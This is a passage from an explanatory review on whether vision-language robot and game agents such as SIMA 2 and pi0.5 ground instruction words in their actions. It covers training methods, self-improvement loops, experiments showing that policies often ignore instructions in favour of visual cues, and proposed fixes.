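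This is a good argument that photographs leave things out, but a less convincing one that each learner has to act for itself. If a robot with force sensors squeezed an orange and recorded the result, another network could learn from the recording how soft oranges are. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn from recorded actions, as long as the recordings contain the right ones. In practice, however, people have written down and photographed far more of the world than they have measured by touch. No recording can cover every question that a learner might settle by trying something out.

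Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes an internal vector represent pencils. They draw on theories in which a state represents something if it meets two conditions: it must carry information about the thing, and evolution or learning must have shaped it to do so. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing shaped them for that purpose, so under these theories they don't represent it.

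A captioner seems to meet both conditions. Its features respond to pencils, and training strengthened those features because they helped the captioner produce the word "pencil" for the right pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even some text-only models qualify. These models are connected to pencils through the people who wrote the text, and further training with human feedback can reward them for being right about the world. A sceptic might reply that this feedback rewards whatever the raters approve of, which is not always true.

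On this account, having a body isn't enough for understanding either. A robot might fetch pencils by heading for anything thin and yellow. Training has then shaped its state to find thin yellow things rather than pencils, so it will bring back a yellow drinking straw just as readily.

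## Do today's agents ground language in their actions?

Many agents that follow instructions are now built around vision-language models, which have learned from far more pictures of pencils than the number of pencils any robot will ever pick up. Such an agent may know what a pencil looks like, but the word "pencil" is grounded in its actions only if it acts differently when told "hammer" instead.

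### How a vision-language model becomes an agent

A vision-language model produces text, so the simplest way to make it act is to write movements as text. RT-2, a robot model that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, represents actions as tokens, so it can produce a movement in the same way as a word (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*). *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a similar method for an agent that plays video games. A small version of Gemini receives recent frames and an instruction, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

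Engineers can also add a module that produces movements directly. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, describe such a module in $\pi_{0.5}$ (2025), a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in small steps. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, train a similar module by mixing a recorded movement $a_1$ with random noise $a_0$:

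$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a_1, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v(a_t, t, C) - (a_1 - a_0)\rVert^2$$

$t$ lies between 0 and 1, $C$ contains the features of the images and the instruction, and $v$ is the network's output. If the recorded action turns a joint by 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the correct output is 1.0 for any mixture of the two. The robot has no recording to copy when it acts, but if the network outputs 1.0 at each of ten steps of size 0.1, the value moves from −0.4 to 0.6.

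Both kinds of model learn to act mainly by copying recordings of people. For SIMA 2, some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others played in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so the words came before the actions. Without training on these recordings, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the games and simulators used for training, and the larger Gemini Pro at only 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts.

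But training on actions can damage what the model already knows. After ordinary robot training, a model that Lian and colleagues tested answered a mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish. Engineers therefore often continue training on images and text at the same time. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, write the combined loss as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{robot}}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid v, \ell)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{image-text}}}\big[\log p(\ell' \mid v, \ell)\big]$$

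where $v$ is the image, $\ell$ is the instruction or question, $a$ is the recorded action and $\ell'$ is the text that the model should produce. The first term is behaviour cloning and the second is essentially a captioner's loss. Like the 2017 agent with its word-prediction task, such an agent is partly a captioner.

The SIMA Team also mixed the game recordings with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. After this training, SIMA 2 scored lower than Gemini by 4% of Gemini's score on programming, 16% on science questions and 25% on competition mathematics. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in mathematics seems more than minor.

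SIMA 2 can use words that never appeared in its game recordings. Its predecessor learned language from scratch, so it was limited to the vocabulary of its recordings. SIMA 2 follows instructions in German and French, although all its game instructions were in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it interprets this as the red house. It must have learned the colour of tomatoes from Gemini's training data, while it learned how to walk to a house from the game recordings.

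At this stage the agent still learns from a fixed dataset, so small mistakes can lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Later models haven't necessarily changed this. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes $\pi_{0.7}$, a 2026 successor to $\pi_{0.5}$, as combining broader data with changes to the model and its training.

### Learning from its own attempts

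SIMA 2 did not stop at recordings. The SIMA Team next had it practise tasks in the training games, with a reward when an automatic check showed that it had succeeded. They also tested whether it could teach itself a new game, ASKA, in which players build a Viking village. The method is a loop with three parts:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the game and proposes something the agent could probably do.
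2. SIMA 2 tries to do it.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the loop repeats. To measure improvement, the researchers replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". At first the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

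These figures probably overstate the gain, because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and the agent had practised the tasks on the list. In a more independent check, the researchers ran the full loop and then gave the agent instructions themselves. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2. In another experiment, after practising in artificially generated city scenes, the agent also did better on most tasks in natural landscapes.

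SIMA 2's own actions now produce its training data, something Hermann and colleagues thought captioners lacked. But the reward model's scores still determine what meanings the agent learns. If the reward model misclassified a well as a rain collector, SIMA 2 would learn to walk to the well when told to find the rain collector. The SIMA Team also reports that the agent has a short memory and struggles with very long tasks and precise control.

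Robots can learn from their own trials too. The method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) starts from demonstrations and adds the robot's own experience and corrections. A value function estimates how well the task is going, like the critic in the 2017 agent. The policy receives an extra input indicating whether an action turned out better than expected, so it can learn from poor attempts without copying them. Engineers can then set this input to "better" when the robot is in use.

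In *EmboMatrix*, Lei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to plan with ready-made skills such as "pickup" and "open". The model tested its plans in a simulator and received rewards for using the correct format, interacting with objects relevant to the goal, and achieving the goal. On one planning test, this training raised the success rate of a model with 7 billion weights by 58.8 percentage points. Because the skills already worked, the model learned when to use each one, not how to perform it.

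### Robots that ignore the instruction

A captioner can write "yellow pencil" without checking the colour, because pencils are usually yellow. Robot policies can make the opposite mistake and ignore the words, because the scene is usually enough to predict the right action. If every recording with a cabinet in view shows someone opening it, a policy can copy the recordings perfectly without using the instruction.

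Lian and colleagues tested this by hiding the instructions during both training and testing. On 24 simulated household tasks, the policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that received instructions. They also used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a related test on the same tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, which had trained with instructions and lost them only at test time. The table gives success rates:

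| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions (Lian) | Trained without (Lian) | $\pi_{0.5}$ with instructions (Fang) | $\pi_{0.5}$, instructions removed (Fang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with a single task, so the image is enough to identify the task. In the Goal group, several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, start with the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another.

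The success of a policy trained without instructions shows that the tasks don't require language, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Withholding the instructions from a policy trained with them tests this more directly, and the results differ a lot between models. Averaged over the four groups, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 51.7% of the time, while the older $\pi_0$'s success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

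In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, it still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the can.

They give only one task as an example, which doesn't show how often nonsense instructions have no effect. Jiang and colleagues replaced instructions with random sentences and found that this often had a large effect. For $\pi_{0.5}$, success on the Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and on the Goal tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. So the policies do respond to language, but they can often do the usual task without it.

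The most useful test gives the robot a different but sensible instruction in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the scene's old task 60.9% of the time. Some of the new tasks were also hard in themselves because they involved unfamiliar objects or long sequences. But on one group of tasks, removing the old task's object from the scene raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%. The old object had evidently been drawing the robots away from the one they were supposed to pick up.

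### How much can the instruction add?

Lian and colleagues derive a limit on what a policy can gain from instructions. It mirrors the result for models that answer questions about images, with the instruction $\ell$ now in the place of the image. If the loss is the usual negative log-probability, the instruction can lower a policy's best possible loss only by the information it adds about the recorded action $a$ once the image $v$ is known. This is called the mutual information, and with $H$ again standing for uncertainty it is

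$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell)$$

Mutual information is symmetric. What the instruction reveals about the action is exactly as much as the action reveals about the instruction, so

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The last term, the uncertainty about the instruction given both the image and the action, can't be negative. Using the instruction can therefore lower a policy's loss by at most $H(\ell \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction given the image alone.

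Suppose a desk holds a pencil and a mug. If the instruction names the pencil in half the recordings and the mug in the other half, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is 0.69 and the policy can gain a lot from the words. If 99% of the instructions name the pencil, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is 0.06. If all of them do, it is zero, and a policy that ignores the words can reach the lowest possible loss.

Despite the limit, a policy can still use the instruction, but training does little to make it do so. Xu and colleagues point out a further imbalance in that a recording with 60 frames contains 60 images and 60 actions but only one instruction.

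A low loss can also hide the problem. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings. Its loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a policy with instructions, but it hardly ever succeeded in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

### Instructions that a policy encodes but doesn't follow

Jiang and colleagues looked inside policies to see how they handle the instruction. In October 2026 they reported testing four models in scenes with several objects within reach. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, the robot still went for the old one in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models also did this with real objects. All four models failed this test, which is close to the pencil-and-hammer test of grounding in action.

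Two of the four models also learn to predict future images, which the 2017 agent did as an extra task. These two failed at least as badly as the others.

Yet simple classifiers could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations of two of the models. This is unsurprising, because those activations belong to the words of the instruction itself. The effect of training on robot recordings is more informative. Before this training, instructions that named the same object had similar activations, but afterwards the activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the failure.

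Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, published in November, got closer to a cause by blocking connections inside $\pi_{0.5}$. They kept the instruction the same but swapped the requested object with another one. The arm usually went to the place where the object had been during training. The instruction can influence the arm by two routes. It can affect how the model processes the image, which helps the model find the named object, or it can act on the movements directly. The table shows how often the robot reached the moved object:

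| Connections | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| All intact | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

The model can therefore find the moved object, and the object's new location sometimes guides the arm. More often, the direct route overrides this information, apparently because the policy has learned to associate the object's name with a fixed place. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead to it and blocking the direct one makes almost no difference (199 of 200), so an ordinary test would never reveal the conflict.

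A model that fails to follow an instruction may still be responding to it. Zhang and colleagues found that when they asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, three of six models went to the place from the scene's old task, but $\pi_0$ and usually $\pi_{0.5}$ went to where the newly requested object used to be. In Jiang's tests, however, $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly picked up the old target. The two results may be compatible, because if objects from different tasks had occupied the same spot during training, an arm that went to the new object's usual place would find the old target there. The studies also used different pairs of scenes and requests.

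### Can training or guidance fix this?

The derivation suggests collecting recordings that pair the same scene with several instructions. This partly works in the LIBERO Goal tasks, where trained policies depend heavily on the instruction. But the policies are tested on the same instructions they were trained on, so they can succeed by telling a few sentences apart without understanding the words in them. Researchers can also add alternative instructions, with suitable actions, to existing recordings. Jiang and colleagues mention a method of this kind for robot navigation.

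Another approach is to change the training objective. Lian and colleagues reward the policy for actions that reveal the instruction:

$$\text{reward} = \log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction also equals the factor by which the instruction raises the action's probability. If the image alone gives "pick up the pencil" a probability of 0.5, and the arm's movement raises it to 0.95, the reward is 0.64. If the image already gives it 0.99, the reward can't exceed 0.01. In a simulator with four tasks, a policy trained with a practical approximation of this objective succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training. With real vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The average reward still can't exceed $H(\ell \mid v)$, so the reward can help a policy use the ambiguity in its recordings but can't add any. Lian and colleagues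 say the fundamental solution is to collect ambiguous scenes.

Gerigk and colleagues instead make the visual cues less reliable. In their main test, a policy learned two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and was then tested on each task from the other position. After standard training, $\pi_0$ never succeeded and did the wrong task 99% of the time. They then added a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image features, and adjusted the features to make it fail. Because the visual cue keeps changing while the instruction stays the same, the policy learns to rely on the instruction. With this training, $\pi_0$ succeeded 48% of the time and never did the wrong task.

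The method is less reliable with $\pi_{0.5}$. It worked in two of three training runs, and success on the familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues tested only settings with two tasks. They also tried a simpler approach, penalising attention to the image. This made the internal activations much more sensitive to the instruction, but $\pi_0$ still did the wrong task 68% of the time. So even when the activations respond strongly to an instruction, the model won't necessarily follow it.

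Engineers can also correct a policy while it runs, without retraining it. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the robot would move 2 cm left, towards the mug, without an instruction, but only 1 cm left when told "pencil". Setting $\omega = 3$ triples that 1 cm difference, so the robot moves 1 cm right, towards the pencil. In the paper's tests of new instructions in old scenes, this method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained policy supplied the no-instruction movement.

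Strengthening the instruction's whole effect also strengthens the direct route that leads the arm to an object's old place, so Zhang and colleagues strengthen only the route through the image and suppress the direct one. This raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% in trials where objects had moved. The robot still failed in most of these trials, but the gain suggests that the model already had some grounding that its actions hadn't shown.

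### How often do studies show that language mattered?

These failures might suggest that researchers rarely check whether language contributes to their results. An evidence audit that Guo and colleagues published in August 2026 suggests otherwise. They examined 105 papers on agents that use language, identified what each paper claimed that language does, and recorded what evidence it offered:

| Evidence | Papers |
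|---|---|
| Changing the language component changed the agent's behaviour | 97 (92.4%) |
| A comparison separated the claimed role of language from the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |
| The result of an action led the agent to change a later attempt | 30 (28.6%) |

About four in five papers therefore provided evidence that language contributed in the way they claimed. These shares don't apply to the whole field, because Guo and colleagues chose the papers to cover different mechanisms and included only those with a traceable path from language to behaviour. One author also did most of the coding of the papers.

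The audit also requires weaker evidence than the tests with changed instructions. A paper can support a claim about language by showing that describing movements in words works better than using arbitrary codes, without testing whether the robot picks up a different object when the instruction changes. A high success rate isn't conclusive either. Guo and colleagues note that RT-2 followed a broad range of instructions, but that several possible sources of its success have not been separated. They also cite CogACT, a later robot model, whose success rate changed substantially when its developers replaced the action module but kept the vision-language model.
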